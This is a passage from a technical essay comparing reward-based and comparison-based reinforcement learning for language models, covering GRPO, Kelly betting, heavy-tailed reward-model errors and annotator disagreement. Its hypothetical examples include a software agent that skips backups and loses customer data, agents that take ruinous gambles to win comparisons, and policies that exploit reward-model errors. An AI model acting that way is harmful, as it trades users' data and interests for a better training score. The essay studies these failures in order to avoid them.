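This is negative for every group size. A policy that almost never selects action 1 will therefore have difficulty returning to it unless the groups are large enough to contain several samples of it.

Subtracting the group's mean does not cause this harm if each response's reward depends only on that response. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, study rewards that also depend on the rest of the group, such as a bonus for differing from the other responses. Subtracting the mean then rewards each response for beating the others, even without the division. The same happens if a developer uses win rates within the group as rewards. The group's total reward is then constant, but GRPO still rewards each response for winning.

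### Experiments with and without the division

Yu also tested the division in the single-step simulations with five options, using groups of eight. The table shows how many of each method's 20 runs ended on the option with the highest mean reward.

| Task | GRPO with division | Rewards without division | Comparisons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Heavy-tailed noise | 20 | 18 | 20 |
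| Rewards multiplied by 1,000 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| Frequent small wins, rare large losses | 0 | 20 | 0 |

In the last task, GRPO with division chose an option with a lower mean reward in all 20 runs, as did training on comparisons, even though GRPO received the numerical rewards. Developers might still want the division because without it, the size of each update depends on the scale of the rewards. As the third row shows, training without division failed in six runs when the rewards were very large.

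Yu's paper is a draft, so independent evidence matters. The closest experiment is in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025), which trained models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. This reward is highest on average when the model predicts the true probability.

Log scoring can also create a preference reversal. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening. A forecast of 80% scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't, for an average of −0.50. A forecast of 99% scores −0.01 or −4.61, for an average of −0.93. The overconfident forecast is worse on average but scores higher four times out of five. In a group of two containing both forecasts, GRPO gives the 99% forecast an average signal of +0.6. If GRPO didn't divide by the group's standard deviation, the signal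 would be about −0.21.

Bereket and Leskovec found that, in simulated data with 20 categories of question, GRPO learned to predict 1%, the lowest available probability, whenever the true probability was below one half, and 99%, the highest, whenever it was above. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. The numbers below are the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

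| Method | Simulated data | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO, which subtracts the mean of the other responses | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO, which subtracts a learned estimate of the reward | 0.005 | 0.038 |

All four methods were about equally accurate at predicting which of the two outcomes was more likely, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would have missed the problem. Removing the division was enough to fix the predictions, which is good evidence that the division, and not some other part of GRPO, causes the failure.

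The division often does little harm when each answer is either right or wrong. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* shows that with large groups and binary rewards, GRPO maximises 2 · arcsin(√p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. The 2026 paper shows that GRPO without division maximises p itself. Both objectives rise with p, so they rank policies the same way on a single prompt, but they weight prompts differently. With division, a small improvement in p counts about five times as much at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.5.

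*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports a similar contrast. Removing the division improved the quality and variety of responses when the rewards came from a noisy reward model, but made little difference on mathematics problems with exact marking. The paper's explanation is that the division magnifies noise when the rewards in a group are close together, so rare outcomes may have played no part.

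### What step-by-step comparisons optimise

Most of these methods compare complete responses or trajectories. Yu instead assigns credit to each step, using several trajectories that start from the same state. At each step t, a judge compares the rewards from that step onwards across the trajectories still running. Each action's signal is its share of wins minus its share of losses.

An ordinary policy-gradient update changes an action's probability in proportion to Gₜ, the reward collected from that action to the end. Yu's main theorem gives the average effect of using comparisons instead, which is to replace Gₜ with

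cₜ · uₜ(Gₜ)

Here uₜ(x) is the probability that x beats the reward of an independent run of the current policy that also reached step t, minus the probability that it loses. The factor cₜ is the chance that at least one other trajectory in the group is still running at step t, so steps that few trajectories reach get less weight.

In the running example, suppose the policy takes each action half of the time. Action 1's rare outcome beats 95% of runs and ties with the rest, so its u is 0.95. Action 1's common outcome ties with 45% of runs and loses to 55%, so its u is −0.55. The average signal is 0.1 × 0.95 − 0.9 × 0.55 = −0.4 for action 1 and +0.4 for action 2.

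Yu also proves three results for processes with deterministic transitions and rewards. First, if the policy makes no random choices after a given step, the average update ranks the actions at that step by their true values. Second, an optimal policy is stable, meaning that if a little probability moves to a worse action, training reduces that action's probability again. Third, if a policy could improve by changing an action on its own path, a small probability on the better action will grow.

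These results don't guarantee steady progress from every starting point. Yu found that in 300 randomly generated deterministic processes, the update ranked 107 of 5,011 action pairs (2.1%) in the wrong order when policies chose randomly at every step. The work by Vojnovic and Yun and by Bereket and Leskovec supports the claims about the division in GRPO, but it does not test this multi-step theorem.

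### Where chance enters for language models

Bereket and Leskovec treat a language model as a policy. The state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or parts of words) written so far, and the action is the next token. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, so the transitions are deterministic while the model writes, and randomness comes from other sources.

The model's own sampling can cause a temporary reversal even if every complete response has a fixed reward. Suppose that after action 1 in the running example, the model chose between the two branches and at first picked the good one 10% of the time. The best policy would take action 1 and always pick the good branch, for a return of 10, and it would win or tie every comparison. But action 1 would lose most comparisons until the model learned to pick that branch. If training exactly followed the average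 update in Yu's theorem, with separate parameters for each choice, the probability of action 1 would fall from 50% to about 5% before recovering. With a limited number of samples, the model might stop trying action 1 before it learned to pick the good branch.

Users, tools and real-world experiments introduce randomness that the model cannot remove by learning to write better. Two users can answer the same question differently, a search tool can return different results for the same query, and a server can fail. Suppose a software agent can skip a backup, which saves a minute on most runs but occasionally loses a customer's data. A judge who compares finished runs will usually prefer the one without the backup because it was faster. This is the rare-disaster form of the reversal, and sampling more carefully from the model would not prevent it.

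### Measured differences in tasks with several steps

Yu compared training on rewards with training on comparisons in simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft or making a one- or two-legged body run. Each figure is the average final return over ten runs, and higher is better.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | LunarLander | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with numerical rewards at each step | 1,622 | 1,914 | 252 | −129 |
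| Comparisons at each step | 1,481 | 1,881 | 262 | −128 |
| Reward model fitted to the same comparisons, then PPO | 2,371 | 1,827 | 205 | −208 |
| SPO | 1,310 | 2,564 | 102 | −126 |

The differences between the first two rows are not statistically significant, but results varied so much between runs that only LunarLander gives good evidence of equal performance. The reward model did significantly worse on LunarLander, where it predicted only about 70% of the comparisons correctly. PPO with numerical rewards reached 4,488 on HalfCheetah, far more than any method that used only comparisons. These tasks are a weak test of preference reversal, because most of the randomness after the start comes from the policy itself.

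In another experiment, a language model judged the landings by criteria that included finishing on the left half of the pad, a requirement the hand-written reward left out. Agents trained on its comparisons finished on the left in 99% of the runs that didn't crash, against 52% for PPO with the hand-written reward. But they landed successfully in only 27% of runs, against 81% for PPO. Most early runs ended in crashes, and the judge did little better than chance at telling similar crashes apart.

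Some methods keep the comparisons but restore the size of each win. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, give each comparison a weight of

1 + λ × (difference in reward / average difference in the batch)

where λ sets how much size matters. At λ = 0, every win counts equally. In the running example, if we count only comparisons between the two actions and start from a policy that finds them equally likely, the weighted comparisons favour action 1 once λ exceeds about 1 at ε = 0.1, or about 15 at ε = 0.9. The method did better than unweighted comparisons and ordinary policy gradients on four kinds of routing and packing problem, one of them with random elements. It needs numerical rewards, however, so it can't help when judges only say which outcome is better.

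None of these experiments trained a language-model agent on rewards and on wins in the same multi-turn task. The gene experiments used a language model, but each question needed only one answer, and the control and routing experiments used much smaller networks. A direct test would train the same agent each way on a task with a rare, very bad outcome and compare its average returns.

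## Arguments for expected return and for the majority of comparisons

An agent that learns from rewards and one that learns from wins in human comparisons can choose different actions, even when both do exactly what their developers asked. Which choice is better depends on what the developers should have asked for, a question economists and gamblers argued about long before anyone trained a language model.

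### Independence and utility

The best-known formal case for averaging is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem described earlier, from the 1947 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy its four axioms acts as if maximising the average of some numerical utility. The result depends mainly on the independence axiom, the two-way form of consistency.

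Suppose someone prefers a sure 2 to a gamble that pays 3 with probability 0.45 and 1 otherwise. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether they get what they chose. On heads they do, and on tails they receive 2.5 regardless. Their choice matters only on heads, where the options are the same as before, so it seems they should still prefer the sure 2, as independence requires.

Majority comparison violates it. Without the coin, the sure 2 wins 55% of comparisons. With the coin and independent samples, the gamble wins 60%, because half of the time the other sample is a 2.5, which beats both a 1 and a 2 but loses to a 3. Someone who followed the majority would pick the gamble before the toss and, if the coin came up heads, want to swap it for the sure 2. The sure 2 has the higher expected return both times, at 2 against 1.9 without the coin and 2.25 against 2.2 with it.

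Some philosophers and economists reject independence. Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), argues that a reasonable person may care about features of a whole gamble, such as how bad its worst outcome is. Her argument gives a reason to doubt strict averaging but little support for the majority rule, which ignores how bad the worst outcome is.

A related argument for expected return is that its rankings contain no cycles. In the stake-growing chain, an agent that follows majorities would pay a small fee to swap plan 0 for plan 1, then plan 1 for plan 2, and so on to plan 4 and back to plan 0. It would end up with its original plan after paying five fees. Defenders of comparisons can answer that the von Neumann winner avoids this, because no alternative beats it. But that policy depends on which options are available. With the three actions {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7}, it chooses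 each with probability one third. If the first action is removed, it always chooses the second, although neither remaining action has changed. This is sensible in a contest, where the aim is to beat an opponent, but harder to defend when the agent has no opponent.

The axioms justify maximising expected utility, on a scale determined by a person's choices between gambles. They don't show that an agent should maximise the reward as its designer wrote it. In the main setting of the running example, someone who values returns at face value switches to action 2 when the chance of the rare branch falls to 1 in 91, because they count the gain 90 times as much as the loss. Someone who switches at 1 in 20 counts it only 19 times as much. Both people satisfy the axioms, and both choose action 1 at the true chance of 1 in 10.

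At ε = 0.9, slight risk aversion is enough to make action 2 preferable. If utility is the return raised to the power 0.95, action 1 has an expected utility of 0.99, compared with 1 for action 2. The axioms therefore count against majority voting as a general rule, but they don't determine whether action 1 is the right choice in this variant.

### Many decisions and single decisions

Expected return can also be justified without axioms, because the average return over many independent runs approaches the action value by the law of large numbers. The batch win rates given earlier are also the chance that an agent that always takes action 1 is ahead of one that always takes action 2 after M runs. At ε = 0.1, the first agent is ahead 99.7% of the time after 56 runs. Someone who will face the decision 56 times and cares only about finishing ahead should therefore still choose action 1.

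A person who makes many choices, even ones with different odds, will usually do better in total by picking the option with the higher expected reward each time, provided that the outcomes are independent and no single one dominates the total. The outcomes for many copies of one software agent may not be independent. If the copies all rely on the same server, one fault affects all of them at once.

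Some decisions occur only once, and in those cases action 1 leaves the agent worse off 90% of the time. Even repetition may not justify choosing action 1. In *Risk and Uncertainty: A Fallacy of Large Numbers* (1963), Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 but said he would accept 100 such bets. The chance of losing money over all 100 is less than one in 2,000. Samuelson proved that someone who maximises expected utility, and who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series, should also refuse the series. The average result per bet becomes more predictable as the bets continue, but the possible total loss grows.

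Supporters of expected return also point to rare disasters, such as losing work because the software agent skipped a backup. If skipping the backup saves one minute per run but, once in 1,000 runs, loses work that takes 3,000 minutes to replace, then skipping wins 99.9% of comparisons. On average, though, it adds two minutes per run.

Averaging avoids this mistake only if the estimates are accurate. A set of 500 test runs has a 61% chance of including no data loss, in which case a developer who averaged those runs would also skip the backup. The opposite mistake is possible too. If someone guesses that an action has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a loss of a trillion minutes, the guess adds 1,000 minutes to the expected loss and outweighs everything the developer has measured.

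### Staking everything or staking a fifth

Gamblers and investors have long had a version of this dispute. Suppose a bettor wins 60% of even-money bets and can stake any fraction of their current wealth in each of ten rounds. Staking everything every round gives the highest expected final wealth, 1.2¹⁰ or 6.2 times the starting amount, but the bettor ends with nothing unless all ten bets win, which happens 0.6% of the time.

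John Kelly proposed a different rule in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). For even-money bets, the bettor stakes a fraction of current wealth equal to the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which here is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. In the table, every bettor starts with 1 and faces the same ten bets.

| Fraction staked | Mean final wealth | Median final wealth | Chance of finishing above 1 | Win rate against staking 20% |
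|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0% | 36.7% |
| 10% | 1.22 | 1.16 | 63.3% | 36.7% |
| 20% (Kelly) | 1.48 | 1.22 | 63.3% | – |
| 50% | 2.59 | 0.71 | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| 100% | 6.19 | 0 | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Kelly's fraction beats every other fixed fraction in at least 61.8% of cases, so it is the majority-preferred choice among them. Staking everything has a mean return more than four times as high as Kelly's fraction, but almost always loses to it.

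Kelly also relied on the law of large numbers. Wealth multiplies from one round to the next, so its logarithm adds up, and Kelly's rule maximises the average amount added per round. He wrote that the logarithm had nothing to do with how much the gambler values money. Over a long enough series, a Kelly bettor is almost certain to finish ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction.

Samuelson objected in *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing or Gambling* (1971) that a strategy almost certain to finish ahead need not have the higher expected utility, however long the series lasts. Someone who values each extra unit of wealth equally should stake everything in every round. Someone more cautious, whose utility is −1 divided by final wealth, should stake about 10%. That person will usually finish behind the Kelly bettor but still has good reason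 to keep to the smaller stake, which does better in the bad runs they most want to avoid.

Robert Bell and Thomas Cover supplied a result for people who do want to beat a rival, in *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment* (1980). It holds for any number of rounds, even one. Let K be the Kelly bettor's final wealth and S the rival's. In a single round, if the rival stakes a fraction f, the expected value of S/K is

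0.6 · (1 + f)/1.2 + 0.4 · (1 − f)/0.8 = 1

This is true for every f, so the expected ratio stays at 1 over any number of rounds. Before betting, the Kelly bettor exchanges the starting stake for a random amount drawn uniformly between zero and twice the stake. This is a fair gamble that multiplies final wealth by a random number U. The rival finishes ahead only if U is less than S/K, and the probability of that is at most half S/K. Since S/K averages 1, no rival can finish ahead more than half the time.

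The random multiplier is necessary because, without it, a rival could copy Kelly's bets and then take one more fair gamble that adds 1% to their wealth with probability 99% and otherwise loses everything. The rival would finish ahead 99% of the time. This is the rare-disaster form of preference reversal again, and an agent trained only to win has a reason to take such gambles.

The three positions are compatible because one concerns growth, one personal value and one competition. The choice also depends on whether results add or multiply. Suppose a company gives 1,000 independent bettors a stake of 1 each and cares only about their combined wealth. If they all bet everything they have in each of ten rounds, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one of them wins every round and turns 1 into 1,024, which is more than the 1,000 the company started with. Their combined wealth beats that of 1,000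 Kelly bettors about 98% of the time, but a single bettor lacks this protection because there is no one to share the losses.

### What comparison data can support

Supporters of the win rate point out that a judge who calls one outcome better doesn't say how much better it is. Sriraman and Block doubt that a true numerical reward exists beyond the ranking when people only compare responses. One reply is that choices between gambles can define a numerical scale without anyone stating a number, as in the switching odds above, but ordinary comparison data contain no such choices.

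Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, turn the argument into a theorem. They consider ways of scoring a model against a chosen opponent and impose two conditions. If the model and the opponent each always give one fixed response to one prompt, the score must rise with the probability that judges prefer the model's response. If the model, the opponent or the set of prompts is a mixture, the score must be the corresponding average of the scores of its parts. They prove that only one family of scores meets both conditions, the average of

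h(p)

where p is the probability that judges prefer the model's response to the opponent's, and h is any strictly increasing function. Setting h(p) = p gives the ordinary win rate.

The choice of h can change which action scores higher. If judges follow the Bradley–Terry model and h is the inverse of the logistic link, the score is the difference in expected reward. In the earlier example with noisy judges at ε = 0.9, action 2 scores higher under the ordinary win rate, but action 1 scores higher under the inverse link. Both scores satisfy the theorem, so it cannot be used to choose between the two criteria.

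With error-free judges, p can only be 0, ½ or 1. If h(0) = 0, h(1) = 1 and the opponent is action 2, then action 1 scores 0.1 and action 2 scores h(½), so action 1 scores higher whenever h(½) is below 0.1. The comparisons don't determine h(½), so they don't show that a win should count exactly twice as much as a tie.

Counting outcomes also means that the researcher, not the judges, concludes which action is better, by adding up many answers about returns and giving each the same weight. A judge who prefers a return of 1 to a return of 0.9 has not said that action 2 is better than action 1. The researcher could get a preference between actions by describing both, with their odds, and asking the judge which one to take.

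Zhang and Ranganath also prove that under the Bradley–Terry model, every choice of h leads to the same best language model, because a language model can put all of its probability on the best response. The agent in the running example cannot do the equivalent, since it can choose an action but not the branch that follows. For ordinary training on single responses, however, the choice of h may matter little. In their experiments, how well training optimised its objective predicted performance better than the choice of objective did.

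### When a large learned reward is an error

A more practical argument for comparisons is that a reward model may be wrong about the rare branch. Such an error can change an action's estimated value by any amount, but it can change a win rate by no more than the branch's probability. If the rare branch's true reward in the running example were 0.5 and the reward model estimated it at 10, a developer who averaged the learned rewards would choose action 1 by mistake.

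*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the learned reward as the true value plus an error. Developers usually penalize the KL divergence, which measures how far training has moved a model from its starting point. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average learned reward and a divergence close to zero. When the heavy tail comes from the errors, these policies may be no better than the starting model.

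Suppose, for example, that the error in the learned reward exceeds any large number t with probability 1/t³. Training could raise the share of responses with errors above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. That would add at least about 10 to the average learned reward at a divergence of only about 0.02. If the errors followed a standard normal distribution, the same change would require a divergence of about 50,000. In either case, the win rate would rise by at most 0.001, because the change affects only one response in a thousand.

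The size of rewards can cause damage even when their order stays the same. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) raised a reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs, so an error-free comparison of any two responses would have given the same result as before. Under the usual KL penalty, the learned reward generally kept rising as training moved the model further from its starting point, but the score from a stronger reward model rose and then fell. A penalty that reacts more strongly to large changes in the probability of particular responses made the results much more stable while still using the size of the rewards.

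The heavy tails in that experiment were artificial, and evidence for them in ordinary reward models is weak. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. When they searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, they found only small gains, in text the language model would almost never produce. They could not search every sequence, so more extreme errors might exist.

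Tail estimates can also be wrong in the other direction. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) measured the toxicity of text from language models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input appeared to make the tail much heavier, but with 30,000 prompts the difference shrank to about a thirtieth of its size. The apparently heavy tails came from the toxicity score's upper limit of 1, and they disappeared once Zhou put the scores on an unbounded scale. A developer who estimates the tail of a reward error from a few thousand responses could make the same mistakes, though Zhou did not study reward models.

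Using only the order of the scores does not remove the danger. Best-of-N selection generates N responses and returns the one with the highest learned score, so it depends only on the ranking. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the outcome depends on the true quality of the responses at the very top of that ranking. If errors are independent of quality and normally distributed, results keep improving as N grows. If errors are heavy-tailed, the selected response eventually becomes no better than a random one. If poor responses have the largest errors, the selected response can be worse than a random one, even with normally distributed errors.

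In public data covering 65 combinations of task and learned reward model, Gui and colleagues found that such failures were rare and all occurred in code generation. In a separate test on mathematics problems, one reward model that saw the answers without the questions did best when choosing among 4 answers, and choosing among 256 reduced accuracy by 6 percentage points. An order-based method limits the influence of a mistaken score only while the response that received it stays rare, and the response is no longer rare once selection favours it.

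Rare losses are the clearest reason not to ignore the size of rewards altogether. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose true rewards are heavy-tailed because markets sometimes move by very large amounts. If a developer clips the rewards to a fixed range, the agent has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses. A win rate has the same effect. In Yu's example, it would protect the agent from a mistaken reward of +20 but also hide a real −20.

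A developer can treat large gains and large losses differently. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model to avoid overestimating unfamiliar responses. Policies trained on the resulting scores did better without a KL penalty than with one. A simpler approach is to cap large gains and leave large losses uncapped. In the main setting of the running example, action 1 remains the better choice even if the developer caps the rare reward of 10 at 2. At ε = 0.9, any cap below 9.1 would change the decision, so the developer would need good evidence that the reward is really that large.

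### Voters in place of chance

Disagreement between people can produce the same reversal as chance. Suppose one of ten annotators values response A at 10, the other nine value it at 0.9, and all ten value response B at 1. As in the running example, A wins 10% of comparisons but has the higher total value, 18.1 against 10.

The arithmetic is the same for chance and for voters, but the moral question is different. One person can accept a likely small loss in return for a possible large gain, but when the outcomes are split among voters, nine people lose a little so that someone else can gain a lot. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if the preferences of each individual and of the group satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the group is indifferent whenever everyone in it is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities. The theorem does not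 determine the weights or provide a way to compare one person's 10 with another person's 1.

A majority vote needs no such comparison. When there are only two options, it also gives annotators no reason to exaggerate. If totals decided the outcome, the annotator who likes A could claim to value it at 1,000.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2024) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's answer but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, a reward model fitted to pooled answers ranks responses by their Borda scores. This ranking can differ from both the majority's choice and the ranking by average value.

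Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If every pair is compared equally often, the results are as follows.

| Response | Wins against the other two | Borda score (average win rate) | Fitted Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% | −1.24 |

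Most annotators rank A first, but the reward model scores B higher. Whether this is a fault depends on how strong people's preferences are. If the majority values A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the minority values them at 0, 1 and 0.5, then B has the higher average, by 0.94 to 0.60. If the values are instead 1, 0.1 and 0 for the majority and 0.9, 1 and 0.95 for the minority, then A has the higher average, by 0.96 to 0.46. Each group ranks the options the same way in both cases, so the developer could not determine which case applies from comparisons, even if they contained no errors.

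In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why reward models work well in practice if they can miss the majority's choice. They argue that this is because developers usually collect one label for each pair of responses, and they prove that the reward model then gives its highest score to any response that wins all of its labelled comparisons. But a single label may not match the majority's preference. In the example above, if a different random annotator labels each pair, A wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time.

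When several people label each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing their answers with a single majority verdict. The reward model then ranks responses by how many others they beat, which puts A first. This suits a developer who wants the majority's choice. But it discards the difference between a 60% majority and a 100% one, so a developer who wants the highest average value loses some of the only evidence about how strongly people feel.

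Following comparisons can protect average utility better than fitting a reward model. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study annotators who disagree and whose individual choices follow a logistic link. They measure distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves.

A case with two responses shows where the loss comes from. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the temperature c is 0.1. One annotator in ten values A at 1 and B at 0, and the others value A at 0 and B at 0.022. The vote is almost tied, yet A has an average value of 0.10 and B only 0.02. If the others liked B slightly more, B would win the vote with about a fifth of A's average value. In general, the ratio of A's average value to B's is about 1/(2c) when judges are accurate, because a strong preference can add no more than half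 a vote above an even split.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning never does much worse than this ratio and that no method using such comparisons can guarantee better. Ordinary reward training can do about twice as badly without a KL penalty. With the penalty, its distortion can grow exponentially with 1/c or have no limit, depending on which pairs the developer chooses to compare.

This result doesn't apply to a single judge and a chance event, where a reward model can score each branch separately. To do the same with voters, a developer can record who gave each answer and fit separate scores for each person or group. The developer must still assume that different people's scores are on the same scale, although each person's scale depends on how consistently they answer.

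Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a method for cases where the developer does not know who disagreed. Distributional preference learning gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single number, and a wide range can indicate disagreement. The developer can then choose responses by a low point in that range instead of the average. In tests on data that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, this made the reward model less likely to favour harmful answers when prompts were designed to get around a model's safety training. The rule helps when a response would badly harm a minority. It would not help the annotator who values A at 10, because a low point in A's range reflects the nine people who like it less.

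Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that both criteria can ignore a large minority. If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer another, reward training and Nash learning without a penalty both give the first response every time. They propose a policy that chooses each group's favourite response with a probability related to the group's size. With three or more responses, comparisons do not fully determine the group sizes, so the method uses the range of sizes that fit the data. For the ten annotators, an exactly proportional policy would give response A one time in ten, whether the one annotator who prefers A valued it at 10 or at 1.1.
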